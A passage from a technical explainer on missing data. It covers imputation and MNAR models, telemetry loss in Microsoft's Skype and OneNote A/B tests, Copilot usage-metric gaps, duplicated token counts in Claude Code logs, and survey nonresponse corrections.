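W is the average of the variances that the usual formula gives for the individual copies, B is the variance of the estimates across copies, and m is the number of copies. The 1/m term accounts for the analyst having made only a few copies. Here, in squared percentage points, W is 0.25 and B is 6.5, so the total is 0.25 + (1.2 × 6.5), or about 8. The standard error is the square root of this, 2.8 points, which agrees with the standard error of the weighted estimate.

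Real tables often have gaps in several columns. One popular method, multiple imputation by chained equations, first fills each gap with a random value from the same column. It then predicts each column's missing values from all the other columns, one column at a time, and repeats this process over the whole table. The software by Morvan and colleagues can do this on data sets too large to fit in a computer's memory.

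Rubin's rule accounts for random error and uncertainty about the imputation model's parameters, but not for uncertainty about whether the data are MAR. If failures on the old version lose more records than successes do, all five copies will overstate that version's success rate, and their close agreement will be misleading.

Analysts increasingly use machine learning to predict missing values. Chen, McCormick and colleagues warn that treating these predictions as observed data can bias the results. Prediction-powered inference instead measures the model's average error on events with known outcomes and subtracts it from the average prediction. Most versions of this method assume that the data are missing completely at random (MCAR). Chen, McCormick and colleagues extend it to data that are missing at random (MAR), with gaps in any combination of columns. In large samples, their estimates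 are at least as precise as those from weighting the complete rows alone, however poor the predictions are.

### Modelling losses that depend on the outcome

If failures leave fewer records than successes on the same version, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), and neither weighting nor imputation by version removes the bias. The analyst has to make an assumption about how the loss depends on the outcome. Two families of models do this by splitting the joint probability of the outcomes Y and the pattern of gaps M in different ways:

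- Selection models: P(Y, M) = P(Y) × P(M | Y)
- Pattern-mixture models: P(Y, M) = P(M) × P(Y | M)

A selection model describes how the outcome affects the chance that a session leaves a record. Suppose the company's engineers believe that a failed session is half as likely to leave a record as a successful one on the same version. Each recorded failure should then count twice as much as each recorded success. The estimated success rate is 990/(990 + 220), or 82%, for the new version and 30/(30 + 140), or 18%, for the old. The estimated overall rate is 43%.

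A pattern-mixture model describes how the recorded and unrecorded sessions differ. Suppose the unrecorded sessions on each version succeeded 10 percentage points less often than the recorded ones, which means they succeeded 80% of the time on the new version and 20% on the old. The overall rate is then 45%.

The recorded data can't confirm either assumption, so it makes sense to choose whichever model the available experts can judge. Engineers may know how often a crash prevents the app from sending a record, while support staff may have a better idea of how the unrecorded sessions went. Either model can support a sensitivity analysis.

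Some selection models do estimate the dependence from the data. The best known, economist James Heckman's 1979 model, assumes that the random influences on the outcome and on the tendency to leave a record together follow a bell curve, and it estimates the correlation between those influences. If they don't follow a bell curve, the correction can be wrong.

Another approach uses a variable that affects whether a record arrives but has no effect on the outcome. The company could create one by setting randomly chosen apps to send their records sooner. If the success rate among recorded sessions differed between those apps and the rest, that would be evidence that the loss of records depends on the outcome.

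### Using a language model to narrow the bounds

The company may still have the text of a conversation when the outcome record is missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) proposes having a language model read every conversation and answer a question about it, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. The method uses the conversations with recorded outcomes to learn how the model's answers relate to real outcomes, rather than treating the answers as the true outcomes. It then works out which outcomes in the other conversations could have produced the answers seen there.

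Suppose the support company saved all 10,000 conversations. Among sessions with an outcome record, the language model answers "solved" for 90% of successes and 30% of failures. Among the 8,800 unrecorded sessions, it answers "solved" for 60%. If u is the success rate in those sessions, then:

0.9u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.6

This gives a u of 50% and an overall success rate of about 54%. Subtracting the model's average error, as in prediction-powered inference for MCAR data, would have given a u of 64%. That correction is wrong here because the model makes more mistakes on failures, which are much more common among the unrecorded sessions.

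The calculation assumes that, among sessions with the same true outcome and any recorded background variables, the model's answers have the same error rates whether or not the outcome record arrived. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong call a measurement that meets this condition a weak shadow variable. It can be inaccurate or biased, and even random noise qualifies, though noise wouldn't narrow the bounds.

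With two possible outcomes and an informative yes-or-no answer, the method gives a single estimate. Customer ratings from 1 to 5 have more unknowns, so a yes-or-no answer usually leaves a range. For each possible answer f, the method requires that:

Σ α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f)

The sum runs over all ratings y. α(f, y) is the share of all conversations with answer f and a recorded rating of y, and β(f) is the share of all conversations with answer f and no rating. The unknown w(y) is the number of missing ratings of y for each recorded one. Linear programming finds the lowest and highest average ratings that satisfy all these equations.

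Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested this on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They removed some of the ratings and tried to recover the average. Without the language model's answers, the bounds were 2.05 rating points apart on average, which implies that about half the ratings were missing. With them, the bounds were 0.23 points apart, and their midpoint was off by 0.06 on average.

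The midpoint's error was about 41% lower than that of the classical MNAR methods it was compared with. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the pattern-mixture model in the comparison assumed that conversations with the same answer had the same average rating whether or not the rating was recorded. That is a MAR assumption, so the model was likely to do badly on data that were MNAR by design.

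The missing ratings were also simulated, with language models playing customers with different personalities and estimating how likely each was to leave a rating. Among conversations with the same true rating, that likelihood differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between different answers, so the main assumption held fairly well, though real customers might behave differently. The researchers recommend asking the model factual questions from the point of view of a neutral auditor, because if the prompt describes the customer's personality, the model's answers can reflect traits that also affect whether the customer leaves a rating.

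Crashes could easily violate the assumption in telemetry. A crash stops the app from sending the outcome record, and it also cuts the conversation short, which makes the model less likely to answer "solved". Suppose the model therefore answers "solved" for only 10% of the unrecorded failures instead of 30%. If it still answers "solved" for 60% of all unrecorded sessions, then 62.5% of those sessions succeeded, and the true overall rate is 65%, 11 points above the method's estimate.

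Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong include a sensitivity analysis for such cases. It lets the odds of a missing outcome vary with the model's answer, up to a factor the analyst chooses. Here, a factor of three would make the range wide enough to include the true 65%, but the analyst would need to know how crashes affect both the conversations and the records to choose that factor.

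## Field studies of telemetry loss in Skype and OneNote

A company seldom learns what its lost records contained, but it sometimes fixes the bug that lost them and repeats the measurement. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes five A/B tests at Microsoft in which missing telemetry undermined the result. Microsoft repeated two of them after fixing a bug. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the existing version of its software (the control group) or a changed version (the treatment group) and compares the two groups' metrics.

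Skype, Microsoft's calling app, tested a new design for the screen that asks users to rate a call. Ratings in the treatment group were 8% higher, which surprised the team. They found that a bug had stopped the new version from sending poor ratings, causing a 13% difference in telemetry loss between the groups. When they fixed the bug and reran the test, the two designs did equally well. If the true average was 4 stars and 13% of the treatment group's ratings went missing, the missing ratings would have to average about 1.9 stars to raise the recorded average by 8%. The data were missing not at random (MNAR), because the loss depended on the rating itself.

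An experiment in OneNote, a note-taking app, tested whether new users would use the app more if they saw one introductory screen instead of three. Among new users, the one-screen group had about 4% more recorded people than the three-screen group and appeared to use the app less. A bug in the three-screen version had stopped it from sending telemetry when people gave up during the introduction. That group's data therefore left out some of its least interested users, which made the group look more engaged than it was. Across all users, though, the group sizes looked normal and the one-screen group appeared to use the app more. The bug doesn't obviously explain that result, but after the fix neither comparison showed an improvement.

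In another Skype test, the team tried four settings meant to improve video on slow connections. Some used a lower bandwidth threshold, which exposed calls to harder conditions and lost more telemetry. The highest and lowest loss rates differed by only 0.7%, but this was enough to invalidate the comparison. The treatment itself caused the difference in loss, so the team had no bug to fix.

In a Skype test of a new video decoder on phones, both groups lost telemetry at similar rates, and none of the metrics changed significantly. But Skype sends its most important events first and holds telemetry back when a call needs the bandwidth. Video events had low priority, and more than 10% of them never arrived. The team couldn't tell whether the decoder had no effect or affected only the calls whose video events were lost.

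The fifth test concerned people who used headsets. Their call ratings arrived reliably, but headset use was recorded in a low-priority event that often went missing. Without that event, a rating can't be assigned to either headset users or everyone else. A metric can therefore be biased even when nearly all its own values are present, if the field that defines the group is missing.

### Two sources of bias

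Gupchup and colleagues describe these problems with a simple model. Let Y be the outcome of an event, T be 1 in the treatment group and 0 in the control group, and L be 1 if the record was lost and 0 if it arrived:

Y = β₀ + β_T × T + β_L × L + β_int × T × L + random error

β_L is the difference between lost and recorded events in the control group. β_int is how much the treatment's effect on lost events differs from its effect on recorded ones. If l₁ and l₀ are the loss rates in the treatment and control groups, the average difference between the groups over all events is:

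β_T + β_L × (l₁ − l₀) + β_int × l₁

The paper calls β_T the treatment effect and the other two terms its bias. But every recorded event has L = 0, so the recorded data give β_T. An analyst would have to add the other two terms to get the effect on all events.

The term β_L × (l₁ − l₀) is the correlation bias, which arises when the two groups lose different shares of their records. Suppose a company tests a new version of its support agent. In both groups, 85% of the recorded sessions succeed but 45% of the lost ones do. If the control group loses 10% of its records and the treatment group loses 20%, the true success rates are 81% for control and 77% for treatment. The new version is 4 percentage points worse, although the recorded rates are identical.

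The term β_int × l₁ is the interaction bias. Suppose both groups lose 10% of their records, and the new version raises the success rate of the lost sessions from 45% to 65%. The overall success rate rises by 2 points, but the recorded rate is still 85% in both groups.

Correlation bias is fairly easy to detect because it requires a difference in loss rates, which the company can measure without knowing the lost outcomes. Detecting interaction bias would require knowing those outcomes. Equal loss rates can even mislead the company into thinking the comparison is fair.

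Neither is easy to correct. Post-stratification is difficult because the bad connections that lose Skype's telemetry also make connection quality hard to measure, and because crashes can lose every record in a group. If the treatment itself changes the loss rate, as in the bandwidth test, Gupchup and colleagues see no option but to use metrics that the loss doesn't affect.

They also write that both terms are zero if the data are "missing at random", which they define as loss unrelated to the treatment and the outcome. This is usually called missing completely at random (MCAR). Data that are only missing at random (MAR) in the usual sense can have either bias if the loss depends on a recorded variable, such as the device, that the comparison leaves out.

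### Sample ratio mismatch

The unequal group sizes in the OneNote test are an example of sample ratio mismatch, a statistically significant difference between the configured split of users and the split in the data. The usual test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the groups. If N users are meant to be split evenly between two groups and the group sizes differ by D, the statistic equals D²/N.

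Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* gives the company's threshold for a mismatch as a p-value below 0.0005. For two groups meant to be the same size, this means D²/N has to exceed about 12, where D is the difference between the group sizes and N is the total number of users. With 1,000 users, the groups have to differ by about 110 people. With 2 million users, a difference of about 4,900, or 0.5% of each group, is enough. Microsoft runs this check before it shows anyone the results of a test.

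About 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests fail the check for sample ratio mismatch, and at LinkedIn the figure was once about 10% for tests that analyse only users who meet some condition. Lukas Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a tool that performed the check, lists these as the only two companies known to have published figures. Both had spent years fixing the causes, so the problem may be more common elsewhere. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists both lost telemetry and incorrect assignment of users to groups as causes.

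Filtering can also remove valid records after they arrive. Microsoft tested increasing an image carousel on its MSN website from 12 cards to 16. Some people used the larger carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them, which made engagement appear to fall. With those people included, engagement rose significantly.

An analyst can't tell from a mismatch how to correct the result. Vermeer gives a real example in which the control group had 9,463 recorded visitors and 235 conversions, such as purchases, and the treatment group had 7,681 visitors and 193 conversions. The conversion rates were 2.48% and 2.51%, so the versions looked equally good. But the treatment page took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. The true treatment rate was 2.04% if the 1,782 missing visitors all left without converting, and about 21% if they all converted.

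A tighter method is available when a treatment can only raise or only lower the chance that a case is recorded. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback and online contributions, lost 32.8% of its control cases and 28.5% of its double-treatment cases, mostly because people deleted their questions before the follow-up. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear, so 20.7% of the surviving control questions already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% in the double-treatment group.

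The researchers used bounds that the economist David Lee published in 2009. The method removes the highest outcomes from the group with more surviving records until both groups have kept the same share of their cases, estimates the effect, and then does the same with the lowest outcomes. Here that meant removing about 6% of the double-treated records, and the main results still held. But Lee's bounds apply only to cases that would have left a record whichever group they were in, so they don't address interaction bias.

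The sample ratio check also misses any loss that is equal in both groups. It normally counts users, so someone who sends most events but not ratings is still counted. The OneNote mismatch was visible only among new users, so an agent that checked only the overall totals would have missed it.

### Measuring how much is missing

The decoder test shows why a company needs to know the absolute loss rate as well as the difference between groups. Gupchup and colleagues give two ways to estimate the absolute rate.

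The anchor method matches client events to more reliable events from a server. When Skype connects a call, its server records an identifier for the call and one for each device on it. An analyst looks for the client event with the same pair of identifiers, and the loss rate is the share of server events with no match. This method detects devices that never send telemetry, provided the server recorded their calls, but it misses anything that happened before a device reached the server. Skype could therefore measure loss among established calls but not among all attempted ones.

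The method also assumes that the server's own records are nearly complete. Wikimedia's *Impact analysis for Haproxykafka data loss* describes a case at the foundation that runs Wikipedia in which they were not. In 2025, logs went missing from two of its servers, for about 13 days on one and 74 on the other. Engineers estimated the loss at up to 1.2 billion page views, roughly 2% of the total. They called this an upper bound, but it assumes each server handled average traffic, so the loss could be larger if these two were busier than most. One server was at a site that mainly serves Europe and nearby regions, and the other at a site for Asia and the Pacific, so a comparison between countries could be off by much more than 2%. The team decided not to correct its metrics.

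A poor anchor can also make loss look worse than it is. Wikimedia's *Implement debugging for events in the Javascript SDK* describes an October 2025 comparison between a signal that browsers send when a page begins to load and an event that they send once the experiment software has loaded. In a day, there were about 4.6 million signals and 3.03 million events, a gap of 34%. The engineer who ran the comparison wasn't sure that the two counts covered the same hours. Some readers may also have left before the software loaded, in which case there was no event to lose. The server rejected only about 2,500 events that day, far too few to explain the gap.

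Leaving a page quickly can also cause real data loss. In *Experimental evaluation of event tracking data loss in a web analytics tool*, a bot made 900 visits to a test page that used Google Analytics. The tool recorded at least 90% of the events when the bot stayed for two or three seconds, but missed many more when it stayed for one. The page was very simple and the visitor wasn't human, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary websites. Still, the result suggests that records of very short visits are the most likely to go missing.

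The sequence method works without a server event. The app numbers its events and saves the counter on the device, and an analyst looks for gaps in the numbers. Suppose the store receives events 41, 42, 45, 46 and 49 from a phone. Four of the nine numbers from 41 to 49 are missing (43, 44, 47 and 48), so the estimated loss is 44%.

If the phone also lost events 50 to 60, the store contains no sign of it. A phone that loses every event has no sequence, so the estimate excludes it. Reinstalling the app resets the counter, and the analyst has to detect these resets separately.

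Even when each event has the same independent chance p of being lost, the method underestimates the loss rate. Both ends of a range are numbers that arrived, so in a range of s numbers only the s − 2 in between can be missing, and the estimate averages p × (1 − 2/s). With a true loss rate of 10%, this is 6% for a range of five numbers and 9.8% for a range of 100. Counting only the numbers between the ends removes this error.

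Gupchup and colleagues tried both methods on more than a billion established Skype calls, ignoring sequences shorter than five. The sequence method consistently gave lower loss rates, by under 0.3% on desktops and about 0.7% on phones. They prefer the anchor method where a good server event exists. The sequence method needed at least two weeks of data to cover enough users, and many Skype tests lasted only days. Ignoring short sequences can also distort a comparison if the treatment changes how often people make calls.

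Sequence gaps are much less reliable when an outage removes many records in a row. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded AI agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded their telemetry. On average, 6.8% of the agents' actions were missing from every log. An estimate from sequence gaps, with an allowance for losses at the end, gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in only 34 of 277 runs. The estimate was too low by an average of 21 actions, out of a total of 316 to 353. In separate simulations where records disappeared one at a time, the same kind of estimate was right 94% of the time. It was almost never right when 5% of the actions bypassed the component that assigned sequence numbers.

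Theodoro got better results by comparing the telemetry with the final state of the system the agents had worked in. Suppose the telemetry contains 80 actions, the final state shows the effects of 60, and 48 appear in both. The telemetry contains 48 of those 60, or 80%, so the estimated total is 80/0.8 = 100 actions, of which eight appear in neither source. With this approach, the interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs.

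Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The calculation also assumes that telemetry loss is unrelated to whether an action's effects are still visible at the end. When Theodoro instead compared two telemetry logs with the same outages, the interval was right in only 10 runs.

### Simulating the lost events

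Once a company knows its loss rate, it can estimate how much the lost events might change a result. Gupchup and colleagues do this with a sensitivity analysis. As in the earlier support-agent example, each group's overall average is a weighted sum of the averages for its recorded and lost events, and the analyst has to supply the average for the lost events. For the control group, the Skype team used values from the worst 10% of recorded calls, because most loss seemed to happen on bad calls. For the treatment group, they started with the control group's values and added the recorded difference between the groups and an assumed value of β_int. The analysis combines the spread of the recorded and lost values in a similar way to calculate a new p-value.

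They applied this to the decoder test, which had about 30 million observations in each group. The best case assumed a β_int of −5% and the worst case +5%. The table shows the estimated change in the treatment group:

| Metric | Recorded data | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls established | −0.04% | −0.04% | −0.04% |
| Video duration | +0.02% | +0.11% | +0.09% |
| Time that video was frozen | −0.03% | −2.47% | +2.43% |
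| Average video bitrate | −0.04% | −0.54% | −0.68% |

The changes in freezing and bitrate were not statistically significant in the recorded data, but they were in both scenarios. The share of calls established hardly changed because it came from a reliable event. The new decoder might have reduced or increased freezing, and the team classed the test as inconclusive.

Lost calls can have this much influence because the scenarios assume they were much worse than recorded calls. If 10% of calls were lost and each had nine times as much freezing as a recorded call, lost calls would contain half of all freezing. A 5% change in freezing in those calls would change the total by 2.5%. The paper describes the range from −2.47% to +2.43% as a large confidence interval, but its width comes from the 5% effect the team assumed, and a larger assumed effect would have widened it.

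### How much loss a test can tolerate

Gupchup and colleagues call loss tolerable if it wouldn't reverse the decision to release a change. To find a limit, they assumed a treatment had no effect on recorded events and tried many combinations of loss rate (0 to 20%) and treatment effect on lost events. A combination was safe if the overall result remained non-significant at the 0.01 level. The safe combinations differed between metrics and types of phone, and no single limit above zero suited every test. They chose 5% for Skype as a compromise that would protect most tests. Microsoft then marked a metric as invalid if it relied on an event with more than 5% loss. The limit applies only when both groups lose records at similar rates.

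The right limit on the loss rate also depends on the size of the test, because a larger test can detect smaller effects and so a smaller bias can change its result. If the loss rate is l and the treatment changes lost events by d standard deviations, the overall effect is l × d. With a million observations in each group and 5% loss, this effect becomes significant at the 0.01 level once d exceeds about 0.07. With 10,000 in each group, the threshold is about 0.7. Other companies therefore can't assume that 5% is safe.

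Reducing the loss avoids some of these difficulties. Raising the priority of one important Skype event cut its loss by 3.8 percentage points. In a laboratory test, shrinking an event from 24 to 3 kilobytes reduced its loss from 30% to 4%. Skype eventually got the loss below 2% for the events it used in experiments.

Wikimedia's *FY25-26 SDS2.1.2 Data Reliability* (2025) leaves open how much event loss is acceptable, but tentatively suggests that 25% loss might damage product teams' trust. One commenter pointed out that nobody can know that no events have been lost. Wikimedia's *Implement debugging for events in the PHP SDK* describes a counter of events sent, which engineers could compare with the number stored. An engineer warned against treating the difference as the true loss, because the two systems report their counts at different times.

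Wikimedia had already lost far more than 5% of events in an A/A test, which compares two identical versions. According to Wikimedia's *EventGate* (2025), the server received 2.69 million events and logged 2.55 million errors for others, an apparent loss of 48.7%. Users' scrambled identifiers arrived in a slightly different text format from the one the server expected. After engineers fixed the mismatch, the rate of incoming events rose from 16.3 to 29.6 per second.

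The two formats differ in only 2 of their 64 characters, so the server probably rejected only identifiers that contained one of those two. A random 128-bit identifier would contain at least one about 49% of the time, which fits the observed loss. If this explanation is right, the loss was unrelated to what readers did on the site. Event counts would have been about half their true values, but averages and rates would have been nearly unbiased. Skype's 5% limit would have ruled out all of these metrics.

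## Usage records of AI coding assistants

Skype's engineers measured telemetry loss by matching events from users' devices to records on a server. GitHub now combines the same two kinds of record in its usage metrics for Copilot, its AI coding assistant. So far the server records mostly add users to the totals and provide little information about what those users did. A company's count of its Copilot users can therefore be fairly complete, while its count of the code they accepted is much less so.

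### Copilot metrics and editor telemetry

Most Copilot metrics come from telemetry that the developer's code editor sends, according to GitHub. If a developer switches this off, some fields lose that person's activity and others don't, as GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports* explains:

| Metric | What happens when editor telemetry is off |
|---|---|
| Active users | The server may still count the developer |
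| Use by editor | Sometimes available from the server |
| Use by feature, language or model | Empty |
| Lines of code suggested, added or deleted in the editor | Empty |
| Share of suggestions accepted | Covers only the other developers |

Network problems and company proxies can also block the telemetry. Before June 2026, a paying user whose telemetry never arrived could be missing from the reports. GitHub then began adding users it could identify only from server records. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now include more of your active users* gives the example of a daily count of active users rising from 1,000 to 1,050. The total includes the extra 50, but their detailed fields stay empty.

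Suppose a company has 300 active users according to the server. Editor telemetry covers 120 of them, who accepted 24,000 lines of code. If a manager asks an agent for accepted lines per active user, the agent gets 200 if it divides by 120 and 80 if it divides by 300.

The average of 200 accepted lines per user is correct for the 120 users with telemetry. It is also correct for all 300 users if the other 180 averaged 200 lines. The average of 80 is correct only if those 180 accepted nothing, so it is the lower bound for all 300. There is no upper bound. If the other 180 averaged 100 lines, the average for all 300 would be 140.

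The June change could also create a false trend. The same company's report might have shown 120 active users in May and 300 in July. If the 120 kept accepting 24,000 lines a month, the agent would report a 60% fall in lines per user, although nobody had changed how they worked. The agent can avoid this by using the reports on individual users to count lines and users for the same 120 people, and stating that they are 40% of active users.

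Missing telemetry can also put people in the wrong group. GitHub's impact dashboard calculates the ratio of the average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged by "engaged" users to the average for "passive" users. Someone who uses only code completions, with editor telemetry off, would presumably count as passive. If engaged users merge 20 pull requests a month and passive users merge 10, the ratio is 2. If half of the "passive" group are actually engaged users without telemetry, that group averages 15 and the ratio falls to 1.3. Skype had the same problem with headset users when the event that defined the group went missing.

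### Revisions to the Copilot metrics

Until July 2026, two fields for suggested lines of code in GitHub's Copilot usage metrics always read 0 for the command-line tool because these lines were not measured. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports*, the tool reports them from version 1.0.57. A company's total can therefore keep rising for weeks as developers install the update, even if they use the tool no more than before. Version 1.0.64 stopped the tool from counting the same edit twice, and between the two versions it may slightly undercount code generation.

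The same release fixed false zeros in the counts of AI credits, the units in which GitHub measures Copilot consumption. GitHub had been dropping credits that weren't associated with an organisation and had failed to match users known only from server records to their billing data, so some people who had used Copilot appeared to have consumed 0.0 credits.

New fields can cause mistakes too. In August, GitHub added a count of jobs started in individual agent apps, under a name that the reports already used for a count of users' prompts. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) warns that the two counts are distinct. An agent that adds up every field with that name in the report would mix jobs with prompts.

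An earlier fault affected data that should have been complete. On 15 April 2025, GitHub discovered during a routine test that its systems had failed to load some of the data behind the Copilot Metrics API, the service that supplies these figures to other programs. Reported usage from 19 March to 14 April was about 10% too low, according to GitHub's incident report (2025). GitHub had corrected the whole period by 17 April. Before the correction, a company with 1,000 units of real usage would have seen about 900. If it had saved that figure and compared it with a later month of equal usage, it would have calculated a false increase of about 11%.

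Comparing the dashboard with the API is a weak check for missing data, because GitHub now builds its dashboards, API reports and exported files from the same telemetry, so they can all match and still be incomplete. Data for recent days are also incomplete at first, and usually take up to three full days to settle.

### Claude Code's repeated and partial counts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a log of each session on the developer's computer. The log includes counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies base their prices on tokens, and developers have written several programs that add up the logged counts to estimate usage and cost.

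Token counts in Claude Code's usage records are hard to add up because it often writes several lines for one response, one for each block of text, reasoning or tool use, and repeats the token counts on each line. Some lines are also written before the response is finished, so they contain only a partial count of output tokens.

The table shows three patterns of output counts for a single response, and the total that each counting rule would give:

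| Counting rule | Lines of 9, 9 and 159 | Lines of 159, 159 and 159 | Lines of 1 and 3, with no final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add every line | 177 | 477 | 4 |
| Keep the first line | 9 | 159 | 1 |
| Keep the last line | 159 | 159 | 3 |
| True output | 159 | 159 | Unknown |

ccusage, a popular token counter, kept the first line logged for each response. In issue 901 of its GitHub repository, *Output tokens undercounted due to first-write-wins dedup of streaming chunks*, the user vibe2viable reported getting about 300,000 output tokens from one day's logs with that rule and 870,000 by keeping the last line instead. vibe2viable didn't state which version of ccusage or Claude Code produced these numbers.

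*Claude usage can be undercounted* (Jaredw2289-svg, issue 888 in the same repository) reports a larger gap with ccusage 18.0.10. For 10 March 2026, the first lines added up to 130,785 output tokens and the last lines to 648,562, about five times as many. The output count changed between lines in 551 of the 606 responses that had more than one line. The issue doesn't give the Claude Code version either. Token Optimizer, another counter, had the same bug until version 5.4.9. The release notes for that version, *token-optimizer v5.4.9*, put the loss at about 28 million output tokens over 30 days.

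Other programs overcounted. The log viewer claude-devtools added up every line, which roughly doubled its estimated cost, until Psypeal (2026) fixed the bug. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) describes one engineer's logs from ten weeks of work, which contained 7,706 lines for 3,738 responses. Adding every line would have given 2.10 billion tokens instead of 0.99 billion.

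Keeping the last line works for the first two patterns. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, documentation from an open-source monitoring project, gives the same rule. The project examined about 3,000 log files from one computer, written by Claude Code versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.251. It warns against another rule that vibe2viable had suggested, keeping only lines that give a reason why the response stopped. In the main session logs, nearly every line of a response gave the same reason, so this rule would keep all the duplicates.

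No rule can recover the token counts in the third pattern. About 10% of the responses that Apache SkyWalking examined never received a stop reason, and 77% of these had a final output count of at most five tokens. Nearly all had gone on to run tools, so they weren't still in progress. Apache SkyWalking marks their token counts as unavailable instead of using the low numbers in the log.

### Subagents and missing sessions

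Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a separate assistant with its own log file. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log included only the token usage of each subagent's final call. The main log recorded 6.0 million tokens for 106 delegated tasks, while the subagents' own files recorded 59.8 million.

A program therefore has to read the subagent files, which can be hard to find. Apache SkyWalking found 2,910 such files, most of them in folders nested one level deeper than the rest. A program that looked only in the top subagent folder would have found 107 and missed 96%.

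Reading every log file can count the same usage twice. In the logs that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, resuming a session created a new file that began with a copy of the old one. Counting both would have raised the token total by 28%. Apache SkyWalking found that resuming a session added to the existing file without copying it. The difference may come from the software version or from how people resumed their sessions, so a program has to check for copies each time. A similar check in *TokTier* (2026), a study of logs from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, removed 26,578 duplicate calls, or 14.7% of the data from one of the two tools.

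When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code calls the model to summarise it, and *RealCompanion* (2026) reports that these calls were missing from the usage logs. In one case they would have added about 4.5% to the tokens processed.

Deletion causes a much larger loss. Claude Code deletes session data after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. On the computer that Apache SkyWalking examined, a separate prompt history listed 345 sessions, but only 15 of them, about 4%, still had a main log.

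A script by bassam, in *Claude Code local token usage summarizer*, prints the earliest and latest dates in the data, which makes such deletions easier to notice. But the dates wouldn't show whether a developer also used a second computer during the same month, because the first computer's logs wouldn't include that usage.

### Why a fixed correction factor is unsafe

An agent that discovers the duplicate lines might be tempted to divide its totals by two. In the data from Vartziotis and colleagues, adding every line multiplied the overall total by 2.12, but the factor depended on the type of token:

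| Type of token | Total from adding every line, relative to the true total |
|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 2.11 |
| Input written to the cache | 2.29 |
| Output | 2.58 |
| Other input | 3.32 |

The cache holds text the model has already processed, and rereading it is cheaper than processing it anew. Cached tokens make up most of the total, so they largely determine the overall factor. Dividing the output total by 2.12 would leave it 22% too high, and output tokens cost far more than cached ones.

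The size of the overcount also differs between files. Apache SkyWalking found that summing every line multiplied usage by 2.18 in the main logs but raised it by only 2% in the subagent logs, where the early lines held very small partial counts. Dividing the subagent total by 2.18 would remove more than half of the real tokens.

Software updates can make a correction worse than the original error. Jaredw2289-svg's measurement suggests multiplying output from ccusage 18.0.10 by about five. If a later version kept the last log line for each response instead of the first, that correction would make an accurate total about five times too high. The agent has to recount each response from the logs, and it can't use a multiplier to work out what happened in sessions whose logs are gone.

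### Finding a gap without finding its cause

When two sources disagree, one may be missing data or they may count different things, and finding out which is much harder than spotting the disagreement. *Claude Code's JSONL Logs Undercount Tokens by 100x*, a developer's post that describes its results as preliminary, compared the logs with the running totals in Claude Code's status bar on two days in February 2026. The model was Opus 4.6, but the post doesn't give the Claude Code version. With duplicates removed, the status bar showed 174 times as many input tokens as the logs on the first day and 102 times as many on the second. For output tokens, it showed 17 and 11 times as many. Cached token counts were much closer.

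The post argues that the logged input counts, most of which were 0 or 1, were placeholders that Claude Code never updated. They may instead have been correct. Claude Code reads most of its input from the cache, which it counts separately. Other input averaged 45 tokens per call in the logs studied by Vartziotis and colleagues, and 30 in the post's data for the first day. Anthropic also describes the input counts as accurate in its documentation for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but this description covers messages sent to a program, not the saved logs.

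The explanation for the output gap is also disputed. The post attributes part of it to reasoning tokens missing from the logs, whereas *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent logs, treats the logged output as including them. A per-token bill might have shown which is correct, but the developer had a subscription.

Vartziotis and colleagues wrote a second program to read the same Claude Code logs, and both programs found exactly 3,738 responses. This is good evidence that they removed the duplicates correctly, but it doesn't show that the logs are complete, because both programs would miss a call that Claude Code never logged.

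The Copilot example has the same limitation. It is easy to find that only 120 of the 300 active users have telemetry, but not why the other 180 have no detailed records. If those 180 used only agent apps, they accepted no lines in an editor, and 80 lines per active user is correct. If a company proxy blocked their telemetry, they may have accepted as many lines as the other 120 users, and the true average could be close to 200.

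## Survey studies: how far nonresponse corrections recover known totals

A company with telemetry for 120 of its 300 Copilot users rarely finds out what the other 180 did. Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who don't respond, but for a few questions an official count gives the true answer for the whole population. For those questions, they can measure how much of the error their corrections removed.

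### Three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses from state and local reports. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count, which none of the three had used to adjust its figures.

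Delphi-Facebook invited people through their Facebook news feeds. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse sent invitations by text message and email. Axios-Ipsos, a much smaller poll, questioned members of a standing online panel. All three weighted their responses:

| | Delphi-Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per round | 250,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and, in some rounds, political party |
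| Share with a high-school education, before weighting | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| The same share after weighting | 21% | 39% | 39% |
| Error in the vaccination rate, mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The education figures are from March 2021, and the true share was 39%.

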